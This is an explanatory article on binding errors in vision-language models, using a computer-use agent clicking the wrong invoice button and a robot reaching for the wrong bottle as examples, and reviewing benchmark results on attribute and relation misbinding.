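# Binding errors in vision-language agents and what they mean for safe autonomous action

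## What binding is, and how an agent acts on what it sees

An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as an image of a blue square and a red circle. A list of these features, "red, blue, square, circle", is the same for both images because it omits binding, the information about which colour goes with which shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) use this pair of images in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* to introduce the binding problem for vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. Such models now also operate software and, in adapted form, move robot arms. If a model attaches a label or colour to the wrong thing, it may click the wrong button or grasp the wrong bottle.

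A feature is a single property that can be present in a scene, such as red, square or "labelled Delete". Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define an object by its set of features and represent a scene in two ways. The feature code has one entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene and 0 otherwise. The object code has one entry for each possible object. The two images have the following codes.

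| Scene | Feature code (red, blue, square, circle) | Object code (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Blue square and red circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

Anyone who has the object code can work out the feature code, but the reverse is not always possible. Seven different object codes give a feature code of four 1s: these two, the four scenes with three of the objects, and the scene with all four. Huang and colleagues define binding as specifying the object code, and they measure in bits how much of that code a model's internal state carries. They also assume that no two objects share every feature. Location counts as a feature, and it is often the only one that differs between look-alikes. This matters a lot on screens, where a page may show the same button ten times.

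A relation is a property that holds between objects, such as "left of", "in the same row as" or "is chasing". In most relations, the objects have different roles. A dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog involve the same animals and the same relation, but with the roles reversed. Binding means representing which features and roles belong to which object. Misbinding is assigning a feature or role that is present in the scene to the wrong object. In human perception, psychologists call this error an illusory conjunction.

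Wrong answers can also come from errors other than misbinding. Suppose a model is shown a row of three cars, red, blue and white from left to right, and asked "What colour is the leftmost car?" *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on such questions, would class the answer "blue" as a misbinding because it matches the colour of another car in the group. The answer "green" is a hallucination because no car in the group is green. A model may also look at the correct car but fail to recognise its colour, for instance by taking a dark red for brown. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish these errors, and tests for hallucination can miss the misbinding because a car and the colour blue are both present.

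The definition classifies answers but may not reveal their cause. If a model could not make out the leftmost car and happened to guess "blue", its answer would still be counted as misbinding. A model could answer "brown" because it misread the shade or because it had no visual evidence at all.

### How a vision-language model works

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides a vision-language model into a vision encoder, a language model and a connection between them. The encoder usually starts by cutting the image into a grid of small squares called patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder then adds a second vector that marks the patch's place in the grid, because otherwise it would treat the patches as an unordered set. In the standard design, it also puts one extra vector, which doesn't correspond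 to any patch, at the front of the sequence.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers that use attention to mix information between vectors. To update a vector, a layer compares that vector's query with the keys of every vector in the sequence. The better a key fits the query, the more its corresponding value contributes to the update. After several layers, the vector for a patch carries information about its surroundings as well as its own pixels. This mixing lets the patches of one object form a shared representation, but it can also add the colour of a neighbouring object to that representation.

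At the end, the extra vector has become a summary token, which represents the whole image. The other vectors are visual tokens, each representing one small patch. Vo notes that a single vector for the whole image may be enough for coarse classification and for matching images with texts. Answering detailed questions usually requires the visual tokens, and so does grounding, which means finding the object or screen position that an instruction refers to.

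*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers the Gemma 3 models, whose encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patch vectors. Averaging neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each representing a square of 56 by 56 pixels. On a screenshot of that size, one token may cover two small buttons, or a button and part of the text beside it.

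A large object poses the opposite problem. Assouel and colleagues point out that it spans several patches, so the model has to tie their features together to represent the object as a whole.

The connection to the language model can be simple. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises the design of Qwen2.5-VL, in which a small network converts the patch vectors so that the language model can take them as input alongside word vectors. Other models keep image and text separate and add attention layers that let the text draw on the image. In both designs, the language model produces its output one token at a time, and at each step it can attend to both the image and the text so far. To complete "the colour of the square is", it has to draw on the tokens that cover the square and leave out those that cover the circle.

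This design has no explicit table of objects and their properties. Some earlier systems came closer to having one. Their encoders first detected candidate regions and then produced one vector for each, though Vo warns that such encoders may miss the wider context. In a patch-based model, binding depends on how training has shaped the vectors and the attention between them.

### The computer-use agent and the two invoices

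A computer-use agent is a model that reads screenshots and operates software by clicking and typing. Developers who follow Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for running a desktop with the company's Claude models, build a loop of this kind:

1. The program around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's task.
2. The model selects a target, such as a button.
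3. The model outputs an action with coordinates, for example a left click at [512, 742], counted in screenshot pixels from the top left corner.
4. The program carries out the click.
5. The program returns a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the number of rounds reaches its limit.

Google documents the same exchange for its own models, and OpenAI lists similar actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing keys. Some agents split the work between two models. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), one model describes the element in words and a separate grounding model turns the description into coordinates. Misbinding can occur at either stage.

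Agents often perform steps 2 and 3 together, with no separate record of the target. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) criticizes this loop for combining the choice of target, the movement and the check of the result. It adds that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether the word belongs to a button, whether that button is enabled, or what should change on the screen after a successful press.

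Suppose a page lists two invoices, each in its own row with its own Pay and Dispute buttons. The buttons are each 80 pixels wide and 30 high, and the table gives their centres.

| Row | Invoice | Status | Pay button | Dispute button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | A | Paid | (900, 300) | (1000, 300) |
| Lower | B | Due | (900, 360) | (1000, 360) |

The user tells the agent, "Dispute the invoice below the paid one." The correct click is at (1000, 360). To find it, the model has to attach "Paid" to A, identify B as the invoice below A, match the lower pair of buttons to B, and attach "Dispute" to the right-hand button of that pair. The other three buttons are distractors, which are non-target objects that share features with the target or could plausibly be acted on.

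| What goes wrong | Click | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misbinding: the model swaps the places in "below" and selects A | (1000, 300) | Disputes a settled invoice |
| Misbinding: the model selects B but assigns A's buttons to it | (1000, 300) | Disputes a settled invoice |
| Misbinding: the model attaches "Dispute" to B's left-hand button | (900, 360) | Pays the invoice that the user wanted to contest |
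| Hallucination: the model reports a third invoice under B | (1000, 420) | Probably none |
| Failure to recognise: the model reads "Paid" as "Past due" | No clear target | Depends on what the agent does next |
| Near miss: the model has the right target, but the coordinates are 20 pixels too low | (1000, 380) | Probably none |

Two different misbindings lead to the same click, so the one that occurred could not be identified from a log of coordinates. Attaching "Paid" to B would be another misbinding, but it would be easier to notice because no invoice sits below B and the instruction would have no target.

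A wrong-element click lands on a working control other than the intended one. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give their own invoice example, in which clicking "Pay now" instead of "Review details" can start a payment, while clicking the background may do nothing. They sort wrong clicks by whether they hit an element or the background, and by whether they fall inside a rectangle around the target, for instance one three times the target's width and height. For B's Dispute button, that rectangle runs from 880 to 1120 across and from 315 to 405 down, so a click on the centre of B's Pay button counts as near, but one on the centre of A's Dispute button counts as far, even though it is only 60 pixels away.

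The distance between a click and its target is therefore weak evidence of the cause. A click on B's Pay button could result from a misbound label, or from correct binding with coordinates that are 100 pixels off. Anthropic's guidance for developers links some patterns of error to likely causes. If clicks are consistently off in one direction, the program probably shrank the screenshot and did not convert the coordinates back. If they land in the right area but still miss, the target may be very small or the image may have lost detail. If they land on the wrong element entirely, the instruction may be ambiguous or similar-looking elements may be nearby. Of these causes, only similar-looking elements suggest a binding error, and even then the click could have another cause.

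The misbinding becomes an action at step 4. Until then it is just a wrong pair of coordinates, with nothing to show which invoice was intended. Anthropic's sample code for validating a click checks whether the coordinates are on the screen, and all four buttons are. The new screenshot in step 5 may reveal the mistake, but only after the click. If Claude returns several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, the text is also entered wherever the click put the cursor before the screenshot is taken.

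Agents can also work from a page's text and controls instead of pixels. OpenAI supports tools that do this, and for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends having the model write code that operates the interface. Code can address a button by name, which prevents clicks that narrowly miss it. The model must still choose the right row, since a search for "Dispute" on this page returns two buttons.

### The robot and the two bottles

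A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers start with a pretrained vision-language model and train it further to output actions, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). For robots that handle objects, the input is usually the current images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. The output is usually a short series of future actions, called a chunk. *FoveaVLA* (2026) builds on one such model, π0.5. In π0.5, a vision encoder turns the images into patch tokens, a language model processes them together with the instruction, and a separate network called the action expert generates the movements. The arm's movements therefore depend on the same kind of visual tokens as a chatbot's answer about a photograph.

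The loop resembles that of the computer-use agent. The robot sends its latest images, the model computes a chunk of actions, the robot executes it, and the next round begins with new images and the same instruction. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) gives the usual chunk size as 10 to 50 actions. At 50 actions a second, the highest control rate that Kadam and Parsa list for the model π0, a chunk of 50 lasts one second. To respond to new images sooner, a robot may execute only the first part of a chunk before switching to a new one. In the example in *VLALagBench* (2026), it switches after five of ten actions.

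In the second example, two bottles of the same shape and size stand on a table. The left one has a blue cap and holds water, and the right one has a white cap and holds cleaning fluid. The user asks the robot to bring the bottle with the blue cap. To direct the arm, the model has to bind the cap colour the user named to that bottle's position. If it binds blue to the right-hand position, the robot reaches smoothly and competently for the cleaning fluid, even though the model has recognised both caps and both bottles correctly.

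Here the misbinding becomes an action when the robot starts to execute a chunk that leads to the wrong bottle. Unlike a click, a reach takes time, and its first part may look much the same for either bottle, so a new image can still correct the course until the gripper closes. Long chunks leave less time for this correction. So does the common practice of computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one, because the robot has already committed to the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready. Kadam and Parsa also note that most of these models keep no memory of earlier time steps. A new image can therefore lead the model to correct a wrong binding or to lose a correct one.

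Many models go straight from images to movements, without any output that identifies which bottle they are reaching for. In the designs that Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical, a high-level model first outputs an intermediate step, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image, and a separately trained low-level model carries it out. A person or a program can inspect that step before the arm moves. A drawn path shows which bottle the arm is heading for, but a subtask such as "pick up the bottle with the blue cap" shows less, because the low-level model can still bind blue to the wrong bottle when the subtask is correct.

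## Attributes assigned to the wrong object

Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they misbind, because accuracy counts all wrong answers the same. To measure the difference, a test must include a record of what every candidate object looks like, so that the scorer can check which object's colour a wrong answer matches.

### How InstaBind-Lite traces a wrong answer

*InstaBind-Lite*, which Xu and colleagues published in August 2026, has such a record. Its 524 images contain 529 groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars, cups, umbrellas or people, and 391 of the groups have three members. The annotations give each object's place in the row, bounding box and colour (for people, the colour of their upper clothing). Xu and colleagues excluded images with severe occlusion, strong reflections, tiny objects or uncertain colours, so the scenes are easier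 to read than many that an agent would encounter.

They generated 9,580 questions at four levels. The examples below use the earlier row of red, blue and white cars.

| Level | Example | Correct answer | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Position to colour | What colour is the leftmost car? | Red | 1,773 |
| 2. Colour to position | Where is the red car? | On the left | 1,773 |
| 3. Through a neighbour | What colour is the car to the right of the red car? | Blue | 2,488 |
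| 4. Verification | Is the middle car red? | No | 3,546 |

Let Q be the set of all questions and W the set of wrong answers. M contains the wrong answers that match the colour or position of another object in the group, and A contains those members of M that match an object directly beside the target. The benchmark's three measures are:

- misbinding rate = |M| / |Q|
- misbinding share of errors = |M| / |W|
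- adjacency rate = |A| / |M|

For the question about the leftmost car, "blue" is a wrong answer (W), a misbinding (M) and an adjacent misbinding (A), because the car next to it is blue. "White" belongs to W and M but not to A, because the white car is two places away. "Green" is a hallucination, so it belongs only to W. If a model answered ten questions of this kind with six correct colours, two "blues", one "white" and one "green", its misbinding rate would be 3/10, or 30%. Misbindings would make up 3/4 of its errors, and its adjacency rate, the share of misbindings that are adjacent, would be 2/3.

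A program assigns these labels, and people who checked 200 answers from the open models agreed with it every time. This supports the way the program sorts answers, but an answer can still match another object by coincidence. Such matches are almost unavoidable at level 2. In a row of three cars, every wrong position is the position of another car, so any wrong blind guess counts as misbinding. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they trace a wrong "yes" or "no" to a source at level 4, which makes up 37% of the test.

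### Results for seven models

Five of the models are open for anyone to download and have about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The other two, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus, run on their developers' servers and are available through an API. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding rate | Misbinding share of errors | Adjacency rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
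| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.89 | 13.65 | 56.62 | 82.65 | 7.07 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.69 | 14.01 | 60.10 | 84.65 | 7.36 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.37 | 34.01 | 74.54 | 78.70 | 7.89 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.30 | 18.58 | 67.07 | 76.97 | 6.88 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.18 | 18.96 | 65.77 | 80.51 | 7.13 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.13 | 5.79 | 29.15 | 78.38 | 9.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.52 | 9.31 | 50.40 | 84.64 | 7.53 |

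The open models have an average misbinding rate of 19.84%, compared with 7.55% for the API models. Without LLaVA-1.5, the oldest of the seven models, the open average would be 16.3%. LLaVA-1.5 had the highest rate, giving another object's colour or position on about 3,260 of the 9,580 questions. Gemini-3.5-Flash had the lowest, making this error on about 555.

Hallucination rates vary much less, from 6.88% to 9.66%, and the model with the fewest misbindings has the highest rate of hallucination. Someone choosing between Gemini and LLaVA-1.5 by hallucination rate alone would pick LLaVA-1.5.

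Accuracy is a better guide, but it ranks the two API models in the wrong order for binding. Qwen3-VL-Plus is slightly more accurate than Gemini but misbinds more often. Xu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the images 1,000 times. The two models' 95% intervals overlap for accuracy but not for misbinding, where they are 5.02% to 6.53% for Gemini and 8.36% to 10.29% for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

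### Do the errors come from the neighbours?

About 81% of the traceable errors match an object directly beside the target, in both open and API models. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete and that the models are not guessing at random. But they give no chance level, and it is high in short rows. In a row of three, the middle object is adjacent to both others, while each end object is adjacent to only one. Copying at random from the rest of the row would therefore produce an adjacency rate of 67%. Given the benchmark's mix of group sizes, the chance rate is about 60% at levels 1 and 2, and about 66% at level 3, where more of the questions are about objects in the middle. The observed 81% is still well above chance, but it is weaker evidence of competition than it appears without that comparison.

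Level 3 can also raise the adjacency rate when a model repeats a word from the question. A model that answers "red" when asked about the car to the right of the red car may be doing this, and the error counts toward the adjacency rate because the red car is always next to the target.

Two cars next to each other in a row may almost touch or stand half an image apart, and they may differ in size or overlap. The benchmark doesn't measure the distance between cars, so its results can't show whether closeness in the image causes the errors.

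Removing the neighbours is a more direct test. For the 4,261 questions at levels 1 and 3, Xu and colleagues cropped each image to the target's box plus a margin of 15% of the box's width and height, and made a wider crop with a 50% margin. Because "third from the left" no longer identifies the target in a crop, they also changed the question, asking for the colour of the object shown or, in the wider crop, of the object nearest the centre. The table gives the misbinding rates in per cent.

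| Model | Full image | Tight crop | Wide crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.57 | 12.72 | 11.24 |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.59 | 13.42 | 12.27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.33 | 15.21 | 18.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 20.56 | 15.61 | 15.84 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 21.76 | 11.19 | 11.92 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.16 | 8.97 | 9.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 8.89 | 10.02 | 11.24 |

The tight crop more than halves LLaVA-1.5's rate and raises its accuracy from 47.92% to 68.06%. MiniCPM-V-2.6 improves by almost the same proportion. Many of these two models' errors on full images probably involved the other objects, although the simpler question may account for part of the gain. InternVL3 hardly changes, and Gemini gets slightly worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that cropping may remove useful context or change the image's scale in ways that don't suit the API models.

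Some of the "misbindings" that remain after cropping must be misread colours or guesses that happen to match another member of the group. A tight crop may still contain a fragment of a neighbour, but it often removes the neighbour entirely, and a model can't copy a colour from an object outside the image. Gemini's misbinding rate is no higher with the neighbours in view than with most of them cut away, so its 5.79% on the whole test may include few real transfers of colour between objects. Gemini also gets 28% of the questions wrong in the tight crop, about the same as in the full image. Because the crop shows little but the target, these errors point to trouble naming the colour or disagreement with the annotators about it.

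*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tests whether models choose another object's colour merely by coincidence. Each colour question in the *CompHall* benchmark offers the correct colour, the colour of another annotated object, and an unrelated colour. If a model's errors did not depend on the image, half of them should be the other object's colour. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters chose that colour in 62% to 77% of their errors, but there were few errors, and only LLaVA-NeXT-7B's preference (17 of 22 errors) was statistically significant. When a plain grey image replaced the photograph, the shares fell to between 46% and 56%.

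The preference for colours in the scene thus seems to come from the image. Chodavarapu still warns against treating this preference as proof of misbinding. On other question types, one model kept a similar preference without the image under a different prompt, which suggests that it came from language patterns. A model may also choose a colour that appears elsewhere in a picture for reasons other than confusing objects.

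### Listing the objects first

Xu and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no crop. They asked the five open models to list the objects and their colours from left to right before answering the question. InternVL3's misbinding rate fell from 14.01% to 9.65%, and MiniCPM-V-2.6's from 18.96% to 15.50%. Both models also became slightly more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL misbound slightly less but lost 2.69 points of accuracy. LLaVA-OneVision became a little worse on both measures.

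LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell from 54.37% to 31.80%, but its misbinding rate rose by only about one point, so nearly all of the additional errors were of other kinds. The model may have been unable to handle the longer instruction. Listing can help a model that can produce a correct list, but a wrong list gives the model an error to build on. Xu and colleagues did not try the method on the API models.

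### Crowded scenes and attributes other than colour

*InstaBind-Lite* covers only colour, in tidy rows of at most six objects, and none of the models tested on it is among the strongest of late 2026. *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?* (Mundra, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of attributes in much more crowded scenes. Its benchmark, *MIMO-Bench*, has 3,402 multiple-choice questions about the type, colour, pattern, shape or material of an object or its parts. By an automatic count, the average target shares its image with 47.7 other objects of its category, so the questions need long descriptions to single it out, such as "the plant whose pot is vertically striped with yellow and white".

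On real photographs, the best model, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, answered 52.8% correctly. People answered 89.3% correctly, and always choosing the most common answer for each type of attribute would score 34.3%. Gemini-3.5-Flash, which reached 80.13% on *InstaBind-Lite*, scored 45.5% on the photographs. It scored 73.0% on the benchmark's synthetic images, and Gemini-3.1-Pro showed a similar jump. Mundra and colleagues could not explain these results and treat them as an anomaly.

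Some attributes were much harder than others. Across the models, answers about pillows were wrong 26.2% of the time for type, 32.1% for shape, 75.3% for pattern and 78.0% for colour. Answers about the material of plant pots were wrong 42.6% of the time. If misbinding follows the same pattern as errors in general, a misbinding rate measured on colour will overestimate the rate for shape and material but be about right for pattern.

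That remains a guess, because *MIMO-Bench* does not check whether wrong answers come from other objects. A model may fail to find the right pillow, or find it and misread it. Mundra and colleagues tried to separate these causes on a subset of 800 questions. When they marked the target in the image instead of describing it, the open models' accuracy rose by 15.5 points on average, but none exceeded about 65%. In a related test, six open models had to both pick the target from four marked boxes and answer the question. Even when they picked the right box, they gave the right attribute only 35% to 53% of the time. Finding the object is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it.

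The distractors also affect performance. Mundra and colleagues greyed out everything outside a 512 by 512 pixel window around the target, without changing the wording of the question or the size of the target. This comparison is cleaner than the crops in *InstaBind-Lite*, although the grey also draws attention to the window. Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 46.3% to 65.5%, and InternVL3.5-14B's rose from 35.4% to 42.5%. Painting over selected distractors while keeping the rest of the scene had a similar effect.

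### Values in the wrong row

A computer-use agent has to bind text more often than colour. Attaching "Paid" to invoice B on the page with two invoices would mean taking a value from the right column but the wrong row. This mistake is common in tests on tables. In *TABVERSE* (2026), many wrong answers to lookup questions were plausible cells from the correct column but the wrong row. *WildTableBench* (2026) separates errors in locating a cell from errors in reading it. Together, these outnumbered reasoning and comprehension errors for nearly all models, and locating errors grew especially fast as models got weaker.

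*TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) included a stronger model, GPT-5.4. It attributed 32% of 100 errors by GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.5-27B to spatial misalignment, and only 4% to misread text alone. Not all of the 32% are misbindings, though. In the paper's own example of misalignment, GPT-5.4 stays in the correct row but reads 11.8 as 15.8, which leads it to choose the wrong group and report that group's value. A person who saw only the final answer would conclude that the model had mixed up the cells.

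Those models also did far better when they could reason before answering. GPT-5.4 rose from 72.1% to 95.6% and Qwen3.5-27B from 51.4% to 96.2%. Yang and colleagues infer that the main difficulty on their tables was doing several steps in a single pass rather than seeing the table. Reasoning helped much less in the crowded scenes of *MIMO-Bench*. On the smaller set of attribute questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high took Gemini-3.5-Flash from 53.3% to 56.9% and left Gemini-3.1-Pro at about 53%.

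## Relations read wrongly

On the page with two invoices, a model can read every value in the right row and still dispute the wrong invoice because it has reversed which one is below the other. Its separate descriptions of the two invoices would still be correct.

### Spatial relations and roles

A spatial relation, such as "the cup is left of the plate", depends on where the objects are. A role is the part an object plays in an action or interaction, as when a dog chases a cat. In both cases, the order of the objects usually matters, as shown in the logical notation left-of(cup, plate) and chases(dog, cat). Some relations have no order. If invoice A is next to invoice B, then B is also next to A, so swapping them doesn't change the relation.

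A model can identify a brown dog and a grey cat correctly and still misread which is chasing the other, because their colours are the same either way. The number of possible answers also grows faster for relations than for attributes. With n objects, "Which one is red?" has n candidate answers, but an ordered relation could hold for n(n − 1) pairs, which is 20 for five objects.

A model can judge many spatial relations once it has bound each object to its position. For example, it can judge "left of" by comparing two horizontal coordinates. It can't tell who is chasing whom this way, because the chaser can be on either side. It has to use posture, direction of movement and which one faces the other. Coordinates aren't enough for some spatial phrases either. For example, "to the driver's left" means the right-hand side of the picture if the driver faces the camera.

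A wrong answer often doesn't reveal which step failed. If a cup is left of a plate and a model says it is on the right, the model may have swapped the two objects or confused left with right, and only the swap is a binding error. Both mistakes give the same answer because "plate left of cup" and "cup right of plate" describe the same arrangement. A model may also rely on expectation, reporting that a cat is chasing a mouse because that is what cats usually do, even when the image shows the reverse. A fair test therefore needs scenes that show each relation in both directions, with as little else changed as possible.

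### Tests that swap the words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds such a test from photographs. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model that detects only which words and objects are present has no basis for matching the captions to the images.

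The model gives each image-caption pair a number for how well the two match. The numbers below are invented to show how the scoring works.

| Image | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
|---|---|---|
| Plants around a bulb | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Bulb around plants | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The text score measures whether the model rates the correct caption above the wrong one for each image. Here it does, because 0.62 is above 0.58 and 0.75 is above 0.70. The image score measures whether the model rates the correct image above the wrong one for each caption. The model fails here because it rates the first caption as a better match for the wrong image (0.70) than for the correct one (0.62). The group score requires success on both, so the model fails it too.

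A model that scored at random would pass the text score 25% of the time, because it must get two independent comparisons right, each with a 50% chance. The same holds for the image score. To pass the group score, a model must rank both correct combinations above both incorrect ones. Four of the 24 possible rankings satisfy this, so the chance level is 16.7%.

None of the 12 model families that Thrush and colleagues tested did much better than chance. On the lightbulb item, only the large version of ViLLA matched all the images and captions correctly, by a margin of 0.00013. Crowd workers, who judged one image and one caption at a time, reached a group score of 85.5%.

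Later models scored much higher. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report a score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, which they used because GPT-5 did not output the probabilities needed to compute the fit. They give the previous best as 58.75%, which other researchers had obtained from GPT-4V with specially designed prompts.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the group score understates what models can do. They propose adding the fits for each complete pairing and choosing the pairing with the larger total. In the invented example, the correct pairing gets 0.62 + 0.75 = 1.37 and the wrong one 0.70 + 0.58 = 1.28, so the model now passes. It had failed because it gave the second image high numbers for any caption, which is a different fault from misreading "surrounding". Under this rule, GPT-4.1 rose to 91.38%, and SigLIP-B16, a small model that compares images with texts, rose from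 10.25% to 67%.

The new rule is also easier. It raises the score expected from random guessing to 50%. The human figure of 85.5% comes from the stricter group score, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 91.38%. The rule also relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the images. An agent that reads one screenshot has no second image to match with the competing description. Its task is closer to the one the text score measures, where the model must choose between two captions for the same image.

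### Which Winoground items need binding

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, describes Winoground as a direct test of binding and role assignment. One item that fits this description has a caption in which a person with a ponytail packs things while another person buys them, and a second caption that swaps the two verbs. To choose the correct caption, the model has to match each action to the right person.

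Other items require different skills. One contrasts three people and two windows with two people and three windows, so a model could fail by miscounting. Another swaps "fire truck" for "truck fire", which tests knowledge of how English compounds work. A third describes a zebra as something that "starts with Z and ends with A". Thrush and colleagues tagged 24 items as needing a non-literal reading of this kind and 41 as containing symbolic depictions, such as a child's drawing.

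*Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found complex reasoning in 19.5% of Winoground items and unusual or nearly ungrammatical text in 12.5%. A Winoground score therefore also reflects how well a model handles these difficulties, and many of the 30% of items a model still fails may have nothing to do with swapped objects.

GPT-4.1's result on *ColorSwap*, a benchmark whose captions swap colour words, supports this reading. Zhu and colleagues report a group score of 91.08%, about 21 points above the model's Winoground score. The two scores alone don't show whether relations are harder for the model than colours or whether Winoground's other difficulties account for much of the gap.

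### Bags of words and blind guesses

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) introduced ARO, a much larger test of attributes, relations and word order. Its relation questions contrast captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The models often treated a caption as a bag of words, ignoring word order. They had been trained to pick an image's caption out of a batch of unrelated ones, and they could usually do this without using word order, so the training did little to teach it.

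The horse example also shows a weakness in the test. Grass doesn't eat horses, so a program can choose the right caption without seeing the image. Hsieh and colleagues showed in *SugarCrepe* (2023) that text-only models could beat vision-language models on several such benchmarks by rejecting implausible or clumsy captions. They wrote new wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, then filtered the set to remove the remaining textual clues. A model could therefore score well on the older tests by picking the more plausible or fluent caption, and any model that scored poorly had failed even with those clues available.

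Kamath, Hessel and Chang used a simpler test in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023). They photographed pairs of household objects in different arrangements, so that the correct captions differed only in a spatial phrase such as "left of", "right of", "on" or "under". Because each pair appears in every arrangement, a model can't pick the right caption just by knowing that mugs usually stand on tables. A version of the model BLIP that came close to human accuracy on ordinary image questions got 56% right, while people got 99%.

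Zhu and colleagues still counted What'sUp among the challenging datasets in 2025. They raised a model's score by as much as 85.7% in relative terms by training it on its own most confident matches. A gain that large requires a starting score below 54%. Their method needs the test images in advance, which an agent facing a new screen does not have.

### Relations in PerceptionBench

The newer tests ask models to answer in their own words, as an agent's model would. To build *PerceptionBench*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (July 2026) looked for the earliest mistake in models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks. They sorted the perception mistakes into ten capabilities and wrote 3,000 questions, each meant to test only one capability. None of the 16 models they tested reached 60% overall.

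*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in September 2026. The table gives the accuracy of four leading models in per cent.

| Capability | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual relation | 69.7 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Attribute | 62.1 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| Localization | 76.7 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 |
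| Counting | 62.4 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| Reading text | 54.9 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 64.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest relation score of the 16 models, and GLM-4.6V had the lowest, at 35.2%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 330 relation questions, which would give a sampling error of about five points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 is therefore probably real, but its lead over Kimi K3 is only five questions, which is within that error.

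The 16 models averaged 53% on relations and 51% on attributes, so relations were not unusually hard in this set. This comparison depends on how difficult the questions in each group were, but it does not support the idea that models have mastered attributes and fail only at relations.

The single relation score also doesn't distinguish errors about spatial relations from errors about roles, or a swap from a failure to see one of the objects. Yao and colleagues' experiments suggest that small details matter a lot. After they trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to crop and enlarge parts of screenshots before answering, its relation score on PerceptionBench rose from 53.9% to 68.5%.

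They then compared crops at their original size with crops enlarged up to four times in each direction. Across all ten capabilities, the trained model answered 52.2% correctly with the original crops and 59.7% with the enlarged ones. Enlarging a crop does not change what it shows, so the gain probably came from acuity, the ability to make out fine detail. Part of it may come from the procedure, because the researchers reused the model's original answers for the enlarged crops but generated new answers from edited records for the original-size crops. They do not report the comparison for relations alone.

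### Relations in HumanSightBench

*PerceptionBench*'s September leaderboard does not include GPT-6 Astra, but *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested it and seven other models. The benchmark has 2,876 questions on 21 abilities. It includes only questions that three people answered correctly and that models had not already mastered.

GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6%. This score is a weak measure of how well it reads relations, because 70.9% of the questions test reading text or recognising shapes and charts. The next table separates four abilities that clearly depend on relations from four that depend mainly on something else. The question counts are inferred from the published percentages.

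| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic relations | 10 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Actions and interactions | 10 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Relative orientation and change of viewpoint | 108 | 23.1 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Line tracing | 25 | 28.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Colour | 156 | 37.2 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Counting | 131 | 10.7 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| Text content | 137 | 16.8 | 42.3 | 45.3 |
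| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0 | 78.1 | 79.7 |

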